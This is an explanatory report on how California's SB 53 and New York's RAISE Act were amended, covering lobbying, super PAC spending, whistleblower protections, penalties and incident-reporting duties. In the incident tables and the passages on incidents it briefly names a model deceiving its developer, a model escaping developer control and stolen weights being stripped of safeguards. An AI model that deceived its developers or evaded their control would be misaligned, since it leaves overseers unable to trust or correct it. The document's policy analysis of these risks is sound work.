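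Companies also hire professional lobbyists for much of this work. Anthropic's lobbyist, from the Sacramento firm Niemela Pappas & Associates, stated the company's support at the hearing. Politico reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party. Democrats hold California's governorship and both houses of its legislature, so those links can get a company a meeting, but they aren't evidence of what it asked for.

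### Campaign money

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterm elections and that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* is sceptical of that distinction.

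The super PAC's main target was Alex Bores, the Assembly author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. In December 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with his bill, Leading the Future launched an advertisement claiming it would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. The primary was more than six months away, and Lapowsky suggests that the group may also have been trying to influence the governor. She quotes an unnamed source whose "gut reaction" was that the super PAC had scared Hochul. The source had seen Hochul's proposed changes but was guessing at her motive.

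Bores had courted the governor too, with a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul still proposed to strike out his entire bill, though nobody can know what she would have proposed without the money. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Groups that favoured AI regulation had spent more than twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him:

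| Source of money | Amount | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $8 million | Against Bores |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | More than $13 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, funded by crypto executive Chris Larsen | $3.3 million | For Bores |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5 million | For Bores |
| AI company employees, giving directly to his campaign | More than $450,000 | For Bores |
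| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | At least $10 million | For Lasher |

These are Transformer's figures from the week of the primary, and later counts differ slightly. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending on Bores at $15 million.

The effect of this money is unclear. Lasher was the favourite from the start. He had worked for Hochul, and both she and the retiring congressman endorsed him. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, and the attacks brought him much friendly press coverage. Lasher then told both AI camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". According to Rogelberg, Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation agenda as Bores.

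Most of the money also came too late to affect the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that by 19 February 2026 Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and that Public First's Democratic arm was only then putting in $450,000. Hochul had signed the bill two months earlier, and the State Senate had already passed the agreed amendment. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "a signal to other politicians" about what happens to those who lead a push for regulation. Leading the Future seems to have borrowed the method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024.

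Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied super PACs support candidates who favour AI safeguards, and another $20 million in July. It barred the group from using the first gift to influence elections, as Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* revealed, though journalists had widely assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements. The company disclosed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors.

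The restriction matters less than it might seem to, because Public First Action could spend Anthropic's money on public education and other donors' money on elections. The two can also be hard to tell apart. One of the group's advertisements said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told people to call him about AI safeguards, but did not mention a vote. Transformer argues that the misunderstanding helped the group, because politicians believed a very rich company would protect them if they supported regulation.

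Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PACs. Anthropic also has a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, which can give to candidates directly. Employees can voluntarily give it up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

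By the November election the Public First network had spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but the comparison means little because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. People who studied the industry told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

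Money did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. NDTV Profit notes, however, that the industry has an advantage at the federal level, because a bill has to get through both houses and past the president, so opponents need only a few well-placed allies to stop or weaken it.

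Wiener was among the winners. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting his campaign for Congress. He had finished SB 53 more than a year before the election, so the money is better evidence that advocates valued his record than that they had paid for it. It may have more influence on his future work, since he will now vote on federal AI bills.

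### What the public record cannot show

Super PACs must report their spending to the Federal Election Commission, so journalists could add up the cost of one Manhattan primary. Anyone can compare two versions of a California bill and see which words changed, but the legislature does not post online who asked for the change.

The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had narrowed SB 53's whistleblower protections between 2 and 5 September 2025. Wiener said he could not recall details from the end of the session. When the newspaper asked who was involved, a spokesperson replied, "we are unable to answer these questions". A records request produced letters that organisations had sent to other committees. The Senate Rules Committee disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but did not require it to withhold them.

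The evidence that companies influenced the text varies in strength. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had held talks with TechNet and received help from Anthropic, which proves contact. Opponents criticised the early whistleblower clauses in their letters, and Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about them, which is evidence that companies asked for changes. The best evidence that opposition changed the bill comes from the Assembly privacy committee's staff, who wrote that it had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of contractors from the protections among the changes. They did not name the opponents. Newsom's administration was negotiating at the same time, so a company's request could have reached the text through the governor's office, Wiener, or both.

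The evidence that OpenAI influenced the text is weaker. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked that meeting federal standards be enough, and SB 53's final text lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws and guidance that meet certain conditions. The clause looks like a small part of what OpenAI wanted, but that resemblance is the only evidence of its influence, and others were also calling for federal standards.

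The evidence of influence is strongest for SB 1047, because Anthropic's requests are public and ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener as saying that the amendments addressed concerns raised by Anthropic and "many others in the industry". Some of those others may have asked for the same changes, so the evidence does not show who was responsible for each one.

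## What changed in SB 53 in the last weeks of California's session?

In August and September 2025, California legislators removed or narrowed much of what a committee had added to SB 53 in July. They removed the duty to report stolen model weights unless the theft leads to death or injury, dropped most workers from the whistleblower protections, and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the maximum penalty for minor violations, so not every change favoured developers. Critics considered the right to redact trade secrets a weakness of the bill, but it was already in the July text.

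### From July to the governor's signature

On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the bill with amendments that Wiener had accepted. The amendments added yearly outside audits, a scale of penalties, and a duty to publish the thresholds at which a company would treat a model as dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the vote as 9–0. The committee later reported it as 10–0, perhaps because a member added a vote after the roll call.

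The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, along with about 260 others. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the committee released SB 53 from its suspense file on 29 August with an amendment that weakened it. The Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 5 September. The privacy committee lists the changes since July without separating the two rounds, so it is hard to tell which concessions were made at the suspense hearing. The Public Press reports that the changes on stolen weights and whistleblowers were floor amendments.

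Cost to the state doesn't explain much about why the final text moved incident reports from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services. Under the earlier plan, the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, mainly on eight staff, according to the California Legislature. The Office of Emergency Services' costs might reach the low millions each year, according to an Assembly Appropriations Committee estimate quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

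The legislature's calendar set 5 September as the last day for floor amendments and 12 September as the end of the session. The 72-hour rule in the state constitution would on its own have allowed changes until about 9 September. The two houses can waive their own calendar, but Wiener would then have needed votes for the waiver as well as for the bill. In practice, he and the governor's office had until 5 September to agree on a text that Newsom would sign.

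Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, explained at its 11 September hearing, transcribed by CalMatters, that the floor amendments were so extensive that the bill had to return to the committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups sent a long letter listing their remaining objections. The committee passed the bill without changing it.

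The Assembly passed SB 53 the next day. The Senate's analysis gives a provisional count of 45–7, the Public Press reported 57–7, and a roll call from the California Legislature lists 59 votes in favour. Assembly members can add their votes later if this doesn't change the result, which probably explains the growing total. The Senate accepted the Assembly's text by 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The analysis prepared for that vote still included an old statement from Wiener's office describing incident reports to the attorney general and a power to redefine which companies the law covered, both of which legislators had removed. Other parts of the analysis described the new arrangements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

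### The terms before and after

| | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if it caused no harm | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable | Reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
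| A model reaching one of the developer's danger thresholds for the first time | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, advisers and board members involved in work on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Trade secrets in published documents | Developers may redact them, with a justification | The same |
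| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published, with redactions | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Maximum penalty | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million per violation |
| Casualties in a catastrophe | More than 100 in the text of 8 July, which the committee changed to more than 50 | More than 50 |

### Stolen weights and other incidents

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that stolen model weights are dangerous even before anyone is harmed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with full control of the weights can undo that training. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called such a theft a "huge, huge red flag" for the authorities.

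Suppose thieves copy a model in March, spend the spring removing its safeguards, and help someone release a pathogen in June. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. The final text requires no report to the state until the attack has injured someone. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger does not change this, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft does not count as one until it has hurt someone.

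Wiener's staff would not explain individual edits, but the privacy committee listed the narrower incident definitions among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Trade groups had warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain sensitive information sent to the state, and a report of a theft could reveal how a company's defences had failed. However, the July text had already exempted incident reports from public-records requests, so confidentiality is at best a partial reason for the change.

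The July version of the bill would also have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 15 days if it found that its model had crossed the developer's own threshold for helping with biological weapons, even if no theft had occurred. Under the final version, the state might not learn of this until the developer releases the model or, if it uses the model only internally, sends its next summary of internal risks.

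After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that called the rule on deceptive models a world first. It is the only rule that still requires no actual harm. The developer is the first to judge whether a deception has materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

### Who can blow the whistle, and about what

The July text's whistleblower protections covered all employees, but covered contractors only if they worked on catastrophic risk. Some accounts of the change wrongly suggest that it protected every contractor. The final text protects only employees in safety roles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that this leaves out auditors and outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. However, Wiener told the September hearing that the protections would expand to smaller models,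 below the computing threshold.

Encode's Sunny Gandhi, who defended the narrower clause as a compromise, told the San Francisco Public Press that developers did not want to be "dragged in public or in private" by whistleblowers. He was concerned that too many people might misuse the protections. That is a stronger reason to exclude a large company's thousands of ordinary employees than to exclude contractors who work on catastrophic risk, who are a much smaller group and well placed to notice danger. The governor's working group had recommended protecting contractors.

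The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy objected to the narrowing, but both were still on the committee's list of supporters on 11 September, though they may not have had time to update their positions. Trade groups argued instead that existing law already protected whistleblowers and that "specific and substantial danger", the new standard for warnings about catastrophic risk, was too subjective. In the same letter, they cited federal protections for reports of "substantial and specific dangers" as evidence that existing law was adequate.

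The Public Press made a more serious criticism, reporting that SB 53 protects employees only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Its comparison with other whistleblower laws goes further and marks warnings before harm as "Not protected" under SB 53.

That reading seems to be wrong. SB 53's Labor Code provisions use the term "critical safety incident" to define which employees have protection, namely those whose work involves the risk of such incidents. The term does not limit what those employees may report. Legislators made no amendments after 5 September, and the committee's analysis of that text gives two grounds for a protected disclosure. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows one of the following:

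- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

A catastrophic risk is by definition something that has yet to happen. For example, a biosecurity tester might find that an unreleased model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, and that her managers plan to release it anyway. If she has good grounds to believe the model poses such a risk, the law protects her when she goes to the attorney general, even though nobody has been harmed. Wiener told the newspaper in November that he thought the protection applied "before or after" harm. This also holds for reports of SB 53 violations, though the article treated it as true only of catastrophic scenarios.

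The legal standard for whistleblowers is reasonable cause, which is much easier to meet than proof, though Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Her point about scale is stronger, because the first ground covers only dangers large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned that a chatbot was encouraging teenagers to kill themselves would probably not be covered. At the September hearing, Wiener called such deaths horrific but said they "may or may not" fall within the bill's definitions.

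The second ground has no minimum scale. A safety employee who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its published framework is protected even if the omission endangered no one. Other employees may also be protected in that case under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older law that bars retaliation for reporting legal violations. A salesperson who reported that managers had falsified a safety report could probably rely on that section. Neither law would clearly protect her if she reported a dangerous but lawful plan that managers had described honestly.

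The newspaper's wider comparison is more convincing. The newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. SB 53 protects fewer people and, unless the developer has broken the law, covers only the most serious dangers. It also excludes dangers from the federal government's lawful activities, so an employee worried about a military use of a model might have no protection under the first ground.

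### What developers can keep secret

SB 53's text of 8 July already let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, on the same conditions as the final law. The San Francisco Public Press listed the redaction of trade secrets among the ways in which the final law was weaker, and it was weaker in this respect than SB 1047. That vetoed bill would have let the attorney general request unredacted safety protocols, while SB 53 gives the state no general power to inspect what a company has removed.

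Wiener's office said that redaction protects intellectual property. Its press release also compared the bill with the EU's AI Act, under which companies give their safety plans privately to a government agency. SB 53 requires less detail but makes it public. The trade groups thought even this went too far and wanted developers to be free to omit confidential information without explaining each redaction, but the final text kept the duty to explain. The attorney general could presumably try to obtain the unredacted document during a lawsuit, though that is much harder than having a right to read it from the start.

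Legislators did reduce disclosure about models that companies use only internally. The July version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from these models. Companies now send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Wiener explained at the September hearing that the companies had not yet released these models to the public. The trade groups said that a summary every three months was still unnecessary and that the office would need strong security to protect it. Outside researchers lose more from this change than the state does, because they cannot check the assessments themselves.

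Legislators also removed three details from what companies must publish:

- the reasoning behind a decision to release a particular model;
- how much access outside testers had, and whether the company restricted what they could say;
- whether the company could promptly shut down the copies of a model under its control.

A large developer could therefore report that outsiders had tested a model without revealing that they had only two days to do it.

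### The change in penalties

The text of 8 July left the amount of the penalty open. The $10 million maximum came from the committee's amendments a week later, and it applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For everything else, the maximum stayed the same or rose:

| Violation | Maximum in July | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
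| Unknowing, with no material danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing with no material danger, or unknowing with material danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Under the final text, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a company that publishes a report a day late is unlikely to pay $1 million. But the attorney general no longer has to prove that a company knew about a violation, or that it created a danger, to ask for more than $10,000. The trade groups objected in September, calling a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asking for 60 days to correct mistakes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless listed the lower maximum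 among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

The reduction is large for the worst violations. The penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the $1 million maximum is less than 0.2% of even the smallest such company's annual revenue. SB 53 fines companies for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks, not for deaths. The San Francisco Public Press illustrated the size of the maximum fine by calculating that it would come to $20,000 per life in a disaster with 50 victims, but this misdescribes what the penalty is for. Victims can still sue under other laws, and a company that breaks several rules can face several penalties.

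Tsalidis, who criticised the change on stolen weights, saw some value in even a small fine. She said technology companies are "very transactional" and would have no reason to comply without a financial penalty. A fine could also bring embarrassing publicity and lawsuits, which might cost a company much more than $1 million.

### The casualty threshold

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 made the bill stricter. The Public Press attributes the change to the amendments of 5 September, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already marked it in the July amendments. Bauer-Kahan had challenged the higher number at a hearing, telling Wiener that both of them, as Jews, believed every life was sacred and that a hundred "seems like a lot". Her objection is the most likely reason for the change, since her own committee made it. Wiener's spokesman, Erik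 Mebust, defended the use of a threshold by saying, "We had to pick a number." The trade groups' September objections, as the committee printed them, do not mention this change.

The lower casualty threshold matters most for biological and chemical weapons. If a model gave a terrorist expert-level help with a pathogen that killed 60 people and injured no one else, the attack would count as a catastrophe under the final text but not under the 8 July text.

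Legislators narrowed the definition for cyberattacks while lowering the casualty threshold. The July text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The final text covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang used a model's advice to shut down a hospital's computers but made every decision itself, and 60 patients died, the July text combined with the committee's lower threshold would have covered the risk. The final text probably would not. Developers therefore have no clear duty to address such attacks in their safety frameworks, although several already test for them.

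### How the companies responded

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on Monday 8 September, the first working day after the floor amendments. In its letter, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it said it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing before there was "consensus in Washington". Its main argument was that, without a law, competition might lead companies with increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic also praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections", which legislators had narrowed three days earlier to exclude most workers.

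Meta had set up a super PAC to resist AI regulation, but it welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI later lobbied New York to follow SB 53, which suggests that OpenAI found California's final terms acceptable, at least compared with those New York's legislature had passed.

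## How did New York's governor rewrite a bill that had already passed?

Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 only if the legislature then replaced its text. Her opening offer nearly copied California's SB 53. In ten days of bargaining, the bill's sponsors won a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, firmer wording on safety frameworks and a new state office. They lost the ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the duty to warn the state before anyone is hurt.

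### What the legislature passed

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, three days after its last amendment, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). The bill's text, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It called the safety framework a "safety and security protocol" and aimed to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention.

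Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to:

- adopt a written protocol with reasonable protections against critical harm, and publish a redacted copy;
- show the attorney general and the state's homeland security division the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them;
- keep records of its tests that were detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them;
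- put safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A separate clause banned deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It applied whether or not the developer had determined that the model was dangerous, so a company that had run no tests could still have broken it. MultiState wrongly describes the clause as a ban on releasing models that the developer itself had determined to be dangerous. The bill also defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing and testing it, so a developer could not have avoided the ban by using an unreasonably risky model only internally.

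The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a deployment and sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident". The term covered critical harm, and it covered stolen model weights, the failure of important controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting autonomously only if these events gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The San Francisco Public Press (2026) overlooked this test when it wrote that the bill required developers to report thefts unconditionally. But most thefts of a frontier model's weights would probably have met the test, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards. Billy Richling, a spokesperson for the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, told the newspaper that the senator's office saw theft as "enough of a red flag" in itself.

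Legislators had dropped some protections before the June vote. The bill's first version protected whistleblowers, according to MultiState, but its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct.

### Six months of waiting

New York's legislators customarily wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. In June 2023 they passed a ban on non-compete agreements, and Hochul waited until 22 December to request the bill and veto it. She waited almost as long to act on the RAISE Act.

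Both sides used the time to lobby Hochul. The trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto, and the Chamber wrote that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale". According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, insiders thought a veto unlikely, especially after California enacted SB 53. They worried more that industry pressure would lead her to weaken the bill.

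Public opinion gave the governor little reason to rewrite the bill. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour, and cited polls in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill. The polls are better evidence than the letters because people who write to a legislature already care about the subject.

Hochul also raised money from both camps. Bores held a fundraiser for her, and so did the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC, which wanted the bill to look more like California's. Dayen reported in *The American Prospect* that his sources suggested she had delayed her decision so she could collect as much as possible from each side. That is a guess about her motive, and other controversial bills have waited just as long.

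### The redline

The bill formally reached Hochul on 9 December. The same day, she sent legislators a "redline", a marked-up copy showing the changes she wanted. She had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with SB 53's language.

Accounts of what the redline contained come from reporters. *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), in the New York politics magazine City & State, and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) are both based on direct readings of a draft. Lapowsky, Dayen and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* relied on people who had seen it. The accounts agree on the main point, that the governor wanted California's law with few changes.

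The governor had ten days to act, not counting Sunday. Lapowsky gave the deadline as Saturday 20 December, which is ten days counted from 9 December. City & State, which dated her request for the bill to Monday 8 December, gave 19 December.

The sponsors' side refused the offer. Sources told City & State that legislative leaders would not accept a direct copy of California's law, that Hochul's office had hardly discussed a compromise, and that a veto looked likely if neither side moved. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing the redlined version, because the largest developers already had to follow the same rules in California. Signing it would mainly have let New York's own attorney general punish them, so on that view the sponsors had little to lose by holding out.

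Tech:NYC saw the duplication as an advantage. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "we've just created a national standard". Gounardes and Bores wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could build on.

### Why she chose California's text

In the memorandum she issued when she signed the bill, Hochul wrote that, as drafted, it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, because the June text depended on the words "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and a developer could not have known how small a risk of a pandemic a court would tolerate. But SB 53's language doesn't set a limit either. It leaves the developer to decide which risks are acceptable and requires it to publish that decision. Hochul asked for the ban to be removed, though she could have asked for a definition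 of unreasonable risk instead.

The governor gave a second reason in her press release, which praised the final law for creating "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states while the federal government failed to act. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after the redline.

The bill's sponsors blamed industry pressure for the rewrite. Bores cited large technology companies, according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations, and described groups that would "parachute into New York" and pay for online advertisements and text messages against the bill.

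One anonymous source who had read Hochul's redline thought the super PAC Leading the Future had scared her, but her office denied that donations affected its decisions. The timing gives the source's claim little support, because the group began advertising against Bores in the same week as the redline, when the governor's staff had presumably already drafted most of it. Hochul could still have feared the spending that the group had pledged months earlier, but nobody has produced evidence that she did.

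### Agreement, signature and amendment

Bores said he, Gounardes and Hochul reached their compromise during the week of the deadline, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) dates the agreement to Friday 19 December, the day she signed the bill.

The governor signed the June bill unchanged, including its release ban. The compromise was only an agreement that the legislature would pass a chapter amendment. The sponsors' press release that day, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), described terms from the agreement, such as the $3 million fine for repeat violations, as though they were already law, without mentioning that both houses still had to vote on them.

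Hochul called the changes "certain clarifications" in her memorandum, but the amendment legislators introduced in early January was more than twice as long as the law it replaced.

The memorandum and the amendment also differ in two details. Hochul wrote that a developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Under the amendment, the 72 hours also start when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Hochul also wrote that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when somebody else had modified its model. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written by two lawyers, interprets this as a way for companies to limit their liability. The amendment contains no such clause, but it doesn't stop a developer from saying what it does not know.

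A governor who signs a bill before an agreed amendment passes has to trust legislators to pass it. Under the June text, the law would take effect 90 days after signature, on 19 March 2026, unless the amendment became law before then. Richling told the San Francisco Public Press that if the legislature missed that date, "we are not doing our jobs correctly", referring to the whole legislature.

The amendment to the RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until 20 March, according to BillSponsor, and she signed it a week later. Based on those dates, the original act, with its ban on unreasonably risky models and its $10 million penalty, was apparently in force in New York for eight days before the amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

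### The three texts compared

| | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, as reporters described it | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | A protocol with reasonable protections against critical harm | A framework describing how the developer "approaches" its risks | A framework describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten topics |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
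| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if death is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| When the duty to report arises | After critical harm, or an event showing an increased risk of it | After harm | After harm, except for certain deception by a model |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
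| Court order to stop a violation | Available | Not described | Not among the remedies listed |
| State access to the unredacted safety document | On request | Not described | No general right |
| Dedicated office | None | None mentioned | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The final law also assigns the heaviest duties based on a company's revenue instead of its training costs, and it drops the June bill's coverage of smaller models trained on the output of larger ones.

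The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but lost their list of the incidents it covered. According to the San Francisco Public Press, this change took only 12 lines copied from California's law. Under the June bill, a developer would normally have had three days to report stolen model weights. The final law, like California's, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so even a report within 72 hours would come too late to prevent the first death or injury.

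The shorter deadline matters more for certain kinds of deception by a model, which developers must report even if nobody has been hurt. They have three days to do so in New York and fifteen in California. New York's reporting period can also start earlier, because it runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore cannot wait for a long internal inquiry to end, but it does not have to report an incident that it only expects to happen.

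City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists two wording changes, "handles" and "in detail", among the sponsors' gains. A company could describe how it "approaches" the security of its model weights by saying it follows industry standards and reviews them often, but to describe in detail how it "handles" security, it would arguably have to say who can reach the weights and what prevents them from copying the files. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so a vague framework is a greater legal risk in New York.

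The final law drops the release ban, and the sponsors won no concession in return. In place of the ban, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they review risks and safeguards before they deploy a model, and they must publish a summary of the results. Smaller frontier developers have neither duty. A large developer could report that its model gives dangerous help with pathogens and release it the same day. This would break the law only if the developer's own framework prohibited the release, and the developer can change its framework. The final law also returns to a narrower definition of "deploy", which covers only making a model available to others.

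The final law's maximum penalties are 90% lower than the June bill's, and Berman and Oberfield call them modest for companies of this size. Hochul had wanted a maximum of $1 million for all violations, but the sponsors got $3 million for repeat violations. The final law is tougher than the June bill on one point, false statements by developers. The June bill forbade only false statements made knowingly, while the final law forbids materially false or misleading statements unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a careless company can also be liable.

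The June bill contained nothing like the new office, the published accounts of the redline do not mention it, and it is not clear who proposed it. The New York State Senate's text of S8828 places the office under the superintendent of financial services and makes large developers share its costs. These developers must also register, by filing a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years, before they can lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office has no stated power to turn a company down, so registration is not a licence.

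The New York office's most useful power is to write rules. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, while New York's office can adopt regulations and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements". Examples in the text include information after an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. The office might therefore use regulation to recover some of the access to developers' documents that the sponsors lost in December. But "may consider" is weaker than "may require", and a developer could challenge a rule in court by arguing that the legislature had not authorised it.

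### Did Hochul gut the bill, or did the sponsors improve on SB 53?

Dayen called the redline a "gutting" of the RAISE Act, and the San Francisco Public Press described the final law in similar terms. The Public Press found that the provisions favourable to industry matched California's text by about 95%, and judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. The sponsors, however, claimed victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

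They are using different comparisons. Compared with the June bill, the rewritten version is severely weakened, mostly on prevention. The state lost the release ban, the duty to have adequate safeguards, the express right to seek a court order, and early warning of most dangers. Gounardes more or less concedes this, telling the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view".

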